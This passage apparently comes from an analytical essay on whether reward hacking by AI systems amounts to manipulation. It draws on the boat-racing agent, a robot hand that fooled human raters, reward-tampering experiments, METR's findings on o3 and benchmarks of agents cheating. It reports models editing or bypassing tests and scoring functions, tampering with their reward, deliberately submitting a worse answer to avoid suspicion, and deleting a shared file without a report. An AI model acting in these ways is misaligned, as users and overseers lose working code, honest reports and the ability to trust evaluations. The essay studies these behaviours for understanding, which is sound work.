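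In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and his co-authors give a formal definition that covers such failures. They write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two possible policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

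In other words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. To apply this to the boat, suppose that the true reward is 1 for finishing the race and 0 otherwise, and that a boat that tries to finish succeeds nine times out of ten. With invented numbers, the two policies might compare like this:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward (points) | Expected true reward |
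|---|---|---|
| Race to the finish | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 1,200 | 0 |

Switching from racing to circling adds 200 points and removes any chance of finishing, so the two rewards are hackable. The definition of hackability only compares how two rewards rank a set of possible policies in a given environment. It does not refer to learning, a mind, or anyone the policy might affect.

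Hackable pairs are also very common. Suppose a boat has three policies, and the proxy and the true reward rank them in the same order. Staying at the start earns 0 points and has a true value of 0, covering half the course earns 500 points and has a true value of 0.2, and finishing earns 1,000 points and has a true value of 1. A fourth policy finishes 45 per cent of the time and otherwise stays at the start, so it earns 450 points on average and has a true value of 0.45. The proxy ranks this policy below covering half the course, even though its true value is higher.

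Skalse and his co-authors prove that when the set contains every policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Calling a proxy hackable is therefore a weak claim. It means that a change in policy that increases the proxy reward could reduce the true reward, whereas in the boat's case training actually led to such a policy.

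No person's beliefs, feelings or choices played any part in how the boat earned its points. The benchmark score could still have misled someone who saw nothing else into thinking the agent was an excellent racer. But the agent would have learned to circle just as readily if nobody had looked at the score. The effect on readers of the benchmark therefore does not explain the behaviour, and the boat fails the explanatory condition.

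The answer would be less clear if researchers had trained many agents and kept the one whose score impressed them most, because their mistaken admiration would then be part of the reason it was kept. OpenAI does not report selecting the boat's agent this way, and anyone watching could see that the boat was on fire.

### Putting people in charge of the score

Clark and Amodei suggested human feedback as one remedy, and thought a very small amount might have kept the boat from going in circles. Six months later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, described a method for training on such feedback. The method used a reward model, which the paper called a reward predictor, to give a reward to each moment of behaviour. Raters compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and their choices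 kept updating the predictor while the policy trained.

The predictor has to turn choices into numbers. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two clips, the method takes the probability that a rater will prefer the first clip to be

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give each clip a probability of one half, while totals of 2 and 1 give the first clip about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the predictor to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning.

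The method needs little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Human judgement also sometimes worked better than a score. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, raters tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting agent outperformed one trained by a comparable method on the game's own score. This gives some support to Clark and Amodei's hope for the boat.

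But the method could also fail in a new way. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, describes a case that the paper leaves out. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The post calls the hand a "manipulator", but only in the robotics sense of a device that handles objects.

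OpenAI describes the episode in only a few sentences, but the method makes it fairly clear how the robot could have learned this. At first the robot moved at random. In some clips its hand happened to pass between the camera and the object, which on a flat screen looked more like a grasp than a hand waving in empty space did. Raters preferred those clips, so the predictor gave a higher reward to the positions they showed, and training made those positions more common. Random movement seldom produces the fine finger control needed to pick something up, but the hand only has to be in roughly the right place to block the camera's view of the object. Raters then saw more clips of this pose and kept choosing the most convincing ones.

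Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by raters by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a rater would answer at random, however obvious the better clip was. Random mistakes don't favour any particular behaviour, so they largely cancel out over many comparisons. But the mistakes in the grasping task all favoured the same pose, and more comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced it.

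### Whom the hand fooled

The sources differ on who or what the pose fooled. OpenAI writes that the method can lead to policies that trick the human evaluators. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which mentions both the boat and the hand, describes the robot as tricking the reward model. If only the reward model had been wrong, giving a high reward to a pose that no rater would have approved, the hand would be much like the boat, because no person would have come to believe anything false.

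OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth and reports that this addressed the problem, which suggests that the raters had been fooled. The paper also contains some indirect evidence for this. In its simulated robot tasks, raters watched video while the predictor used the simulator's own measurements, such as positions and speeds, so a misleading camera angle could affect only the raters. OpenAI does not say whether the grasping task was set up the same way, but most likely the raters misjudged the clips and the predictor learned to reproduce their mistakes.

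If that is right, the hand differs from the boat in the respect that matters for manipulation. The hand's reward rose because people acquired a false belief. The formal definition does not capture this difference. It fits both cases, because in each a change of policy raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one.

### Changing only the source of the reward

The boat and the hand had different tasks and training set-ups, so they are not a controlled comparison. Christiano and colleagues came closer to one in many of their experiments, where they replaced the human raters with a program that always preferred whichever clip had earned more of the task's real reward, and kept the rest of the method the same. Their purpose was different, since they wanted to know how much worse human answers were than perfect ones.

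They did not report this test for the grasping task, but part of its result is easy to predict. If a program had compared the clips by checking in the simulator whether the fingers had closed round the object, hiding the object from the camera would have earned no reward, and training would not have favoured it. The program might have had its own faults. For example, it might have counted pinching the object without lifting it as a grasp, and the policy might have settled on pinching. That would have been reward hacking like the boat's. The same training procedure can therefore produce behaviour that works by misleading people or behaviour that involves no people, depending on where the reward comes from.

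However, reward hacking doesn't count as manipulation just because people had some part in making the reward. In another test, Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The reward predictor had captured only part of what mattered, and no later comparisons corrected it. A program supplied the answers here too, but human raters who stopped answering that early would never have seen the volleys, so the volleys could not have succeeded by influencing them.

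Christiano and colleagues concluded that developers should keep collecting feedback while the policy learns. This is good advice for Pong, since a rater who saw an endless volley could mark it down. But if misleading behaviour looks right to raters, continued feedback gives them more chances to approve it.

The same problem affects attempts to correct a faulty score with human judgement. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, begin with a reward that a person has written by hand and add a correction to it:

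repaired reward = original reward + learned correction

The method corrects the reward using comparisons between the behaviour that the current reward produces and the behaviour of a reference policy. Where the original reward has ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raise it for the better one. This suits cases like the boat. The paper is not specific to CoastRunners, but Hatgis-Kessell and her co-authors give an agent that loops through checkpoints in a racing task as a typical example of the errors they target. On several reward-hacking benchmarks, their method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

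However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a formula to generate the comparisons in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method would work with raters who could be misled by a behaviour.

### Influence without intent

The hand meets the explanatory condition because the pose became common by tending to make raters believe that the robot was holding the object. Under the broader wording in the Cardiff University post, a belief only has to fall short of some ideal, and a false belief about what the robot is doing falls short. The hand therefore fits that wording even if, as one might object, the raters reasoned perfectly well and only the picture misled them.

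One test of whether someone intends an effect is whether she would act differently if the effect were already assured. A swindler who learned that his victim was already convinced could stop performing. By this test, the trained robot hand did not intend to convince its raters. It would have moved in front of the object even if they had been certain from the start that it was holding it, or if the camera had been off. Its policy turned information about the simulated scene into movements, and the raters were not part of that scene.

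The system arguably did have a model of the raters, since the reward predictor was trained to predict their choices, and OpenAI describes it as the agent's understanding of its goal. But the predictor only gave a number to each moment of behaviour. It did not need to distinguish an object the robot was holding from one a rater merely thought it was holding, because both led to the same choice. A system that meant to deceive would need some way to tell these apart. The predictor was also used during training, and the policy could choose a movement without it.

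So the hand does not meet even a loose requirement of intent, because it had no aim that concerned other people. Joan, who gives her relatives extravagant presents, does have such an aim, though she may not be aware of it. Baron would presumably not call the hand a manipulator, while Pepp and her co-authors could. Dharna and colleagues write that training on human judgement can lead a model to "deceptively shape" what a person sees. "Deceptively" is fair as a description of the effect on the raters, but it would be misleading as a description of a plan.

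### Fireflies and other deceivers

Biologists have long recognised that an organism can deceive without planning to. Females of some predatory fireflies in the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes that females of other species use to answer males. When a male arrives to mate, the *Photuris* female eats him. She doesn't need to know what he believes. Females whose flashes attracted more prey left more offspring, so the imitation spread.

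The philosopher Brian Skyrms discusses these fireflies in his 2010 book *Signals*. On his account, a signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of something false, and it is deceptive if it does so systematically, to the sender's benefit and at the receiver's expense. Neither requires intent. The hand fits this account fairly well. Its pose made a false conclusion more probable, and the raters, who were trying to judge the grasp correctly, were worse off. But deception also requires a benefit to the sender, and while a meal keeps a firefly alive, it's unclear that a reward does a simulated hand any good. Reward resembles a meal only in that it helps to explain why the behaviour became common.

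Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, apply the word "manipulation" to animals. They distinguish it from mind-reading, by which they mean using cues to predict what another animal will do. Mind-reading by the victim, they write, is "not a necessary prerequisite for the evolution of manipulation", although it is probably a common one. An animal whose senses are tuned to reading others gives a manipulator something to exploit. The raters were in the victim's position. They could judge from a flat picture whether a hand was touching an object because they had seen hands touch objects all their lives, and the pose fooled them because of that skill.

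According to *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, Krebs and Dawkins also expected "conspiratorial whispers" to evolve where the two sides' interests agree, and signals that take a lot of effort to produce where they conflict, because each side's gains provoke a response from the other. OpenAI's white lines look like one such response, since they made the raters harder to fool. But OpenAI doesn't report that the robot then found a pose that worked despite the lines, so the comparison is limited.

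The fireflies support the explanatory condition because they suggest that influence without intent need not be an accident. The flash exists because of what it does to males, just as the pose became common because of what it did to raters. The fireflies help much less in deciding whether the flash or the pose is manipulation in the sense that applies to people. *A primer on animal communication* (2013) notes that some students of animal behaviour want to add concepts like manipulation to the idea that signals carry information, or to drop that idea altogether. For them "manipulation" is a technical term that implies no criticism of the animal. A philosopher who thinks that manipulators must intend something can accept all the biologists' findings about fireflies and say that biologists use the word in a different sense.

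Also, no one chose the conditions in which the firefly's flash evolved, and no one could have changed them on noticing that males were dying. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, chose the camera angle from which people judged the grasp, and they could add the white lines when they saw what the robot had learned.

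## Language models that rewrite their own reward

The robot hand raised its reward by leading people to misjudge what they saw. A system that can change the reward directly does not need people to misjudge anything. A boat in a video game can hardly do this, because it can only steer. A language model that reads files and runs code may be able to open the file that determines its score.

### Changing the rule instead of exploiting it

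Everitt and colleagues extend their toy world of rocks and diamonds so that the agent can alter the rule that rewards it:

reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. By mistake, the program starts with these values swapped. A user in the grid corrects them if the agent visits her, but two squares also flip a and b whenever the agent steps on them.

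Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. If it visits the user and then pushes only the diamond into the goal area, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it pushes in the two rocks while the program is still wrong, it earns 2 by exploiting the rule as written. If it sets both a and b to 1 and pushes in everything, it earns 3 by reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering if the agent avoids the user so that she can't correct the program, because the designers were relying on her to do so.

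An agent can also tamper with the information the program receives and leave the program itself unchanged. In another version of the toy world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and the program counts them as real. Similarly, a self-driving car that found a bug in its GPS receiver might stop driving and use the bug to appear to have arrived. A third way to tamper is to overwrite the number after the program has computed it.

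A system can exploit a bad rule without tampering with it, as the robot arm did when it flipped the Lego block but didn't change the program that measured the block's height. A system can also tamper with a good rule, since even a program that measured exactly what the designers wanted would be worth editing if the edited version gave more reward.

As with other kinds of reward hacking, what counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. The two special squares are ordinary parts of the grid until someone decides they represent the reward function. Everitt and colleagues accept that a standard mathematical description of an environment is therefore not enough to identify this kind of tampering.

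### A model with access to its reward function

In the best-known experiment on tampering by language models, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. The series started with sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. They then tested the models in an environment kept out of training, where a model could rewrite its own reward function. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment's design and main results in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

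Some models rewrote their own reward, although no one had trained them to, but they did so less than one per cent of the time. Denison and colleagues then retrained models not to game their training environments, and separately added training meant to make them harmless. Neither eliminated the tampering, though the retraining may still have made it much rarer.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experiments on AI behaviour that might contribute to a loss of human control. Three of the reviewers independently scored each experiment on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that behaviour, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Denison's experiment got the middle score, "proceed with caution", on all three. The review's rules therefore classed its evidence as "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of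 probability.

The main reason for caution is that the series of environments was artificial. Uuk and colleagues think the experiment shows that models can move from simple gaming to tampering, but not that they would do so under ordinary training. They also think it agrees with a 2025 experiment by Alexander Bondarenko and others, in which models cheated at chess. They conclude that there is weak but consistent evidence of reward hacking. But cheating at a chess game set in the instructions is task gaming, which a model could do without any access to its reward, and Uuk and colleagues themselves say that the two experiments measured related but distinct things. There is therefore less evidence for tampering than for reward hacking as a whole.

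### Tomatoes and a bucket

Researchers can avoid the artificial series by giving models an opportunity to tamper without any special training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) does this with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles designed in 2017 for simpler systems. In the Tomato Watering puzzle, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The observed reward depends on how the tomatoes look, while a hidden reward, used only for evaluation, depends on whether the agent has watered them.

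They ran four models through 100 attempts each, with these average results:

| Model | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 |

GPT-5-mini's observed reward was nearly four times its hidden reward, which suggests that it used the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got the same reward on both measures, so it probably did not. No model came close to the highest possible observed reward, which Çağatan and Zhao put at roughly 55. A system focused on making the tomatoes look watered should have scored far above 13.

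These results are weak evidence about what the models were aiming at, because the prompts gave them only the grid, their own symbol and the four possible moves, with no mention of tomatoes, a goal or a reward. A model might have moved to the bucket only because that square looked different from the others.

Another of the puzzles shows that a score can be misleading evidence of an agent's aim. It tests whether an agent will avoid a square that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect, so the score wasn't good evidence that it accepted being shut down. When the shutdown came, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

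Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on puzzles other than the tomato one, including a simplified boat race with much the same flaw as CoastRunners. In the boat race, the two larger ones learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which gave them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. They had shown no such gap before training. The back-and-forth movement earned reward immediately, so training reinforced it before the models had completed a lap. This is enough to explain the behaviour without supposing that the models wanted reward.

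### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training a system with reward need not make it want reward, though people naturally describe a system that edits its reward as wanting more of it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot might even have a reason to leave its reward button alone, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

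Everitt and colleagues make a similar point more formally when they compare two ways in which an agent might evaluate a plan:

- Standard agent: add up the rewards that the reward function will give at each future step, including any changes made to it by then.
- Current-function agent: add up the rewards that the present reward function would give to those same future situations.

The standard agent can gain by editing its reward function, because the edited version will score its future behaviour. If the current-function agent's present function rewards only diamonds, it gains nothing from an edit that would make it collect rocks. But if its present function mistakenly rewards rocks and it foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, it will avoid the user so that the mistake stays in place. Turner's robot resembles the current-function agent, and a reward seeker resembles the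 standard agent.

Some people disagree with Turner. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. A common argument for this view is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, and a system that aims at reward should get more than one that does not. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward, such as getting rubbish into the bin. He adds that evolution selected animals for leaving descendants without producing animals that aim to have as many as possible.

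Turner's position is harder to defend for language models. The robot starts training with no concept of reward, so training has no thought of reward to strengthen. A language model, however, is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it by itself.

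Three tests would help to show whether a system seeks reward or merely has a habit of editing it. In the first, the system chooses between finishing the task without a reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. A reward seeker should take the reward. The second test changes what the system believes about its reward but leaves the task the same. A reward seeker should adjust its behaviour to the new belief, while a habit should persist. In the third, the system knows that its reward is already as high as possible. A reward seeker would then have no reason to edit it, but a habit of editing would continue.

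Denison's experiment meets none of these tests. Turner takes the low rate of tampering as support for his view, and the rate does seem low for models that aimed at reward and could simply rewrite it. But a model that sought reward might also fail to tamper because it did not notice the opportunity or expected to be caught. The rare cases of tampering also need explaining, since the models had never practised it. They may have learned to aim at reward, or they may have learned a general habit of taking shortcuts that occasionally extended to tampering.

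### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best evidence on this question from 2026 comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers studied how models respond to beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their output. They trained copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages written as though a claim about the grader were true, because a capable model may disbelieve a claim that is simply put in its prompt, or recognise a test.

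An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why one such belief is not enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards one style of code and starts to use that style. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards style f and the other authority prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

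grader gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy)

A large positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. It changed comparatively little when they set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, so the model had not just become more obedient to authorities in general.

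They also tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Each figure below rests on about 300 attempts:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
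| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward, even when it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A fixed habit of finishing tasks at any cost cannot explain this result, which is also hard to reconcile with the view that reward only ever creates habits.

But the results do not show that the model valued reward for its own sake, which Turner doubted. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a model that satisfied the grader only to avoid being modified would also count. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning rejects the common opinion that the model was just a reward seeker and concludes that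 "we can't tell what it is". Asking the model is little help because, according to the same discussion, almost any question touching on reward sets off long reasoning about what the situation is really testing.

A model can also think about reward without cheating. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight during one part of its training. Yet *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, another LessWrong discussion, quotes a finding from that research that successful reward hacking remained very rare during that period. Conversely, Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip", which it could do from habit without considering how its reward is computed.

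None of the tests on o3 let the model alter its reward. The strongest evidence that models act on beliefs about reward therefore comes from models that did not tamper with it. Other models did tamper, but they may not have been seeking reward.

### When someone relies on the number

Resolving this dispute would not determine whether tampering is manipulation. Suppose a model does edit its reward function to get a higher number. Only the training algorithm has to process that number, and the algorithm is not a person, so the edit by itself manipulates no one. The model's intention doesn't change this, because intending to raise a number is different from intending to influence a person.

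One might object that developers rely on rewards to see whether training is working and to decide which version of a model to keep. If a model has edited its reward, they may falsely believe that it has become good at its task, and the model has caused that belief.

The objection is right that someone may be deceived, but the deception is a further effect of the edit and may have nothing to do with why the edit occurred. A driver might wind back his car's odometer to stop a service light from coming on, forget about it, and years later sell the car to a buyer who believes it has done fewer miles than it has. He has misled the buyer but not manipulated her. He would have manipulated her if he had wound the odometer back in the same way to get a better price.

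The explanatory condition makes the same distinction here as it did for the boat's score, and selection by developers could again blur it. If developers discard models that they catch making crude edits but miss the subtle edits, the remaining models will make subtle edits partly because those edits leave the developers with a false belief.

A model may also take steps to hide what it has done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model did not alter its reward, but it chose its answer for the impression it would make on anyone who might read it. That is an attempt at trickery, and it would still be one if the model had got the answers by editing a file.

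Everitt and colleagues point out that if others can see an agent's reward function, the agent may have a reason to change that function to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that did this to win trust it meant to abuse would be manipulating people through the edit itself.

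## Coding agents that alter the tests they are graded by

Many language models can access the tests that check their work, although few can access the program that computes their reward. A coding agent is a language model that opens files, runs commands and edits programs with little supervision. Its users usually rely on tests, short programs that run the agent's code on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. An agent that can edit files can often make the tests pass without making the code work.

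The simplest way for an agent to pass without doing the task is to change a test so that it accepts any result. An agent can also special-case the expected answers. If a function should add two numbers and the test tries 2 and 3, the agent can write code that returns 5 for that pair without adding them. If the score depends on speed, the agent can interfere with the timing. Some agents look for an existing solution. NIST, the US standards agency, notes this risk in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks agents to fix real faults in open-source software. Newer versions of the software already contain the fixes, so an agent could find them there.

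### What METR found in o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is a good early record of this behaviour. METR tests how well AI systems carry out software and research tasks, and it found many examples in OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring program compared the result with a reference answer it had already computed. o3 wrote code that searched the running scoring program for this answer and returned it. It also switched off a step the scoring program needed to measure time, so its solution seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. In a third, it replaced the function that judged solutions with one that always reported success.

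Replacing a scoring function in these evaluations is task gaming rather than reward tampering because, as METR points out, the model receives no reward for its score. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat for reward in training and carried this over to tasks that resembled its training.

An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set called RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run. The RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea. The higher rate may instead be because these tasks are harder. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. They occasionally cheated in easier ways, such as starting the clock late.

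Unlike the boat-racing agent that circled for points, o3 could describe what its users wanted. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and its answer was "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, its answers reliably described its hacks as what the user wanted.

METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of the 20 runs. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived and that o3 may have realised this.

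So o3 could often predict that the user would object, but it doesn't follow that its actions were aimed at making the user believe anything. Similarly, a driver who parks in a bus lane to get to a shop knows that the council objects, but he isn't trying to influence what the council thinks.

### How the count depends on the definition

A year later, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such runs:

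| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success confuses skill at finding flaws in a test with the skill the test was meant to measure. Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

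*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison of models that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published in December 2026. Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The differences between the best models are uncertain, because the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

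The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a separate benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Grok. In both comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Google's and xAI's models. Its rate differs between the two, as might be expected when they use different scenarios and the word "cheat" covers many things. The cheating in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, for example, was not much like rewriting a test. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

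Reward hacks can be judged by the act or by the outcome, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, does both. It checks the outcome by running the finished code on tests the agent has not seen, which code that merely stores the visible answers should fail. It checks the act by looking for edits to the test files. It also uses a language model to judge whether the agent hacked. The researchers found this judge highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added little.

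When a test is wrong, judging an agent by its actions can give a different verdict from judging it by the outcome. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, took nine problems from EvilGenie whose checkers reject valid solutions or rely on faulty test data. An agent might write a correct program, see it fail, work out that the test is at fault and correct the test. Judged by the outcome, it has done nothing wrong, because the user gets a working program. Gomez judges by the act and counts a run as a hack if the agent stores answers in its code or modifies the test files, even if its solution is correct.

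Her choice is reasonable because a user who relies on a test needs to know that the agent did not write it, and she loses that assurance even when the agent's correction is right. But whether she now has a false belief about her program depends more on the outcome. An agent that corrects a faulty test and says so has misled nobody. If it corrects the test without telling her, she is right that the program works but has a false belief about the evidence for it.

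METR went further than either rule in one case. In many runs of a programming-contest task, o3 wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR was unsure whether this was really cheating, since there were no answers to find, but it counted the attempts because they looked like something o3 had learned from reward hacking in training.

### A way out for the agent

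Gomez was mainly interested in whether agents would report a faulty test if they could. She gave some of them a tool for reporting problems to an independent authority, some a written policy against hacking, and some both. Eight models made 360 attempts in each condition:

| What the agents had | Rate of hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy against hacking | 9.7% |
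| Both | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely, and the models solved about as many problems as before. On similar problems with sound tests, they hardly hacked. Agents that filed a report almost never hacked in the same run.

These results count against the idea that the agents were trying to make people think well of their code, because an agent with that aim would not volunteer that its tests were faulty and that a pass meant little. It seems more likely that many of the agents hacked because they had no acceptable way to finish the task. OpenAI's agents were in the same situation before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Having no acceptable way to finish does not explain every model's hacking, however. All the hacking that remained in the last condition came from two Gemini models, and when one of these had only the tool or only the policy, it hacked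 more often than before. Nine problems are also too few to show how far the results generalise.

### Testing for intent

When an agent edits a test, the edit usually has at least two effects. The test passes, and a user who sees the pass may come to believe the code works. As with the robot hand, one can check whether the agent intends either effect by asking whether it would still have edited the test if that effect had been guaranteed without the edit.

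Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) made the idea precise in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to the results of its acts and the value, or utility, that those results have for it. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In a simplified form, an agent that chooses act a intends an effect E if

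best expected utility of another act, with E assured ≥ expected utility of a, with E assured

In other words, once the agent no longer has to bring E about, it doesn't need to choose a. Francis Rhys Ward and his co-authors developed the definition further in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and used it to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. Neither version requires the agent to be conscious, because the utilities can simply summarise what the agent would choose in different situations.

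Here is an example with invented numbers. A coding agent values a passing test at 10 and cares about nothing else except effort. It has three options:

- Edit the test. This costs 1 in effort and always works, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9.
- Repair the code. This costs 3 and makes the test pass four times out of ten, so it is worth 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1.
- Do nothing. This costs nothing, but the test fails, so it is worth 0.

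The agent edits the test. If the test were going to pass whatever the agent did, repairing the code would be worth 10 − 3 = 7 and doing nothing would be worth 10. The agent would then do nothing instead of editing the test, so it intended the test to pass.

Next, suppose instead that the user is going to believe that the code works whatever the agent does, perhaps because a colleague has already told her so. This does not make the test pass, and the agent still cares only about the test. All three options are worth what they were at the start:

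| What is assured | Edit the test | Repair the code | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| The test passes | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| The user believes the code works | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The agent would edit the test whether or not this misled the user, so it did not intend her false belief, even if it was certain she would form it. Misleading her is a side effect, like waking the neighbours by mowing the lawn at six in the morning.

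A different agent could behave the same way for a different reason. Suppose it gives no value to passing the test in itself, but a value of 10 to the user believing that the code works, and she believes this if and only if the test passes. The three options are again worth 9, 1 and 0, so this agent also edits the test. But if she were going to believe the code works regardless, doing nothing would be worth 10, and the agent would leave the test alone. This second agent intends the user to believe that the code works, and intends the test to pass as a means to that.

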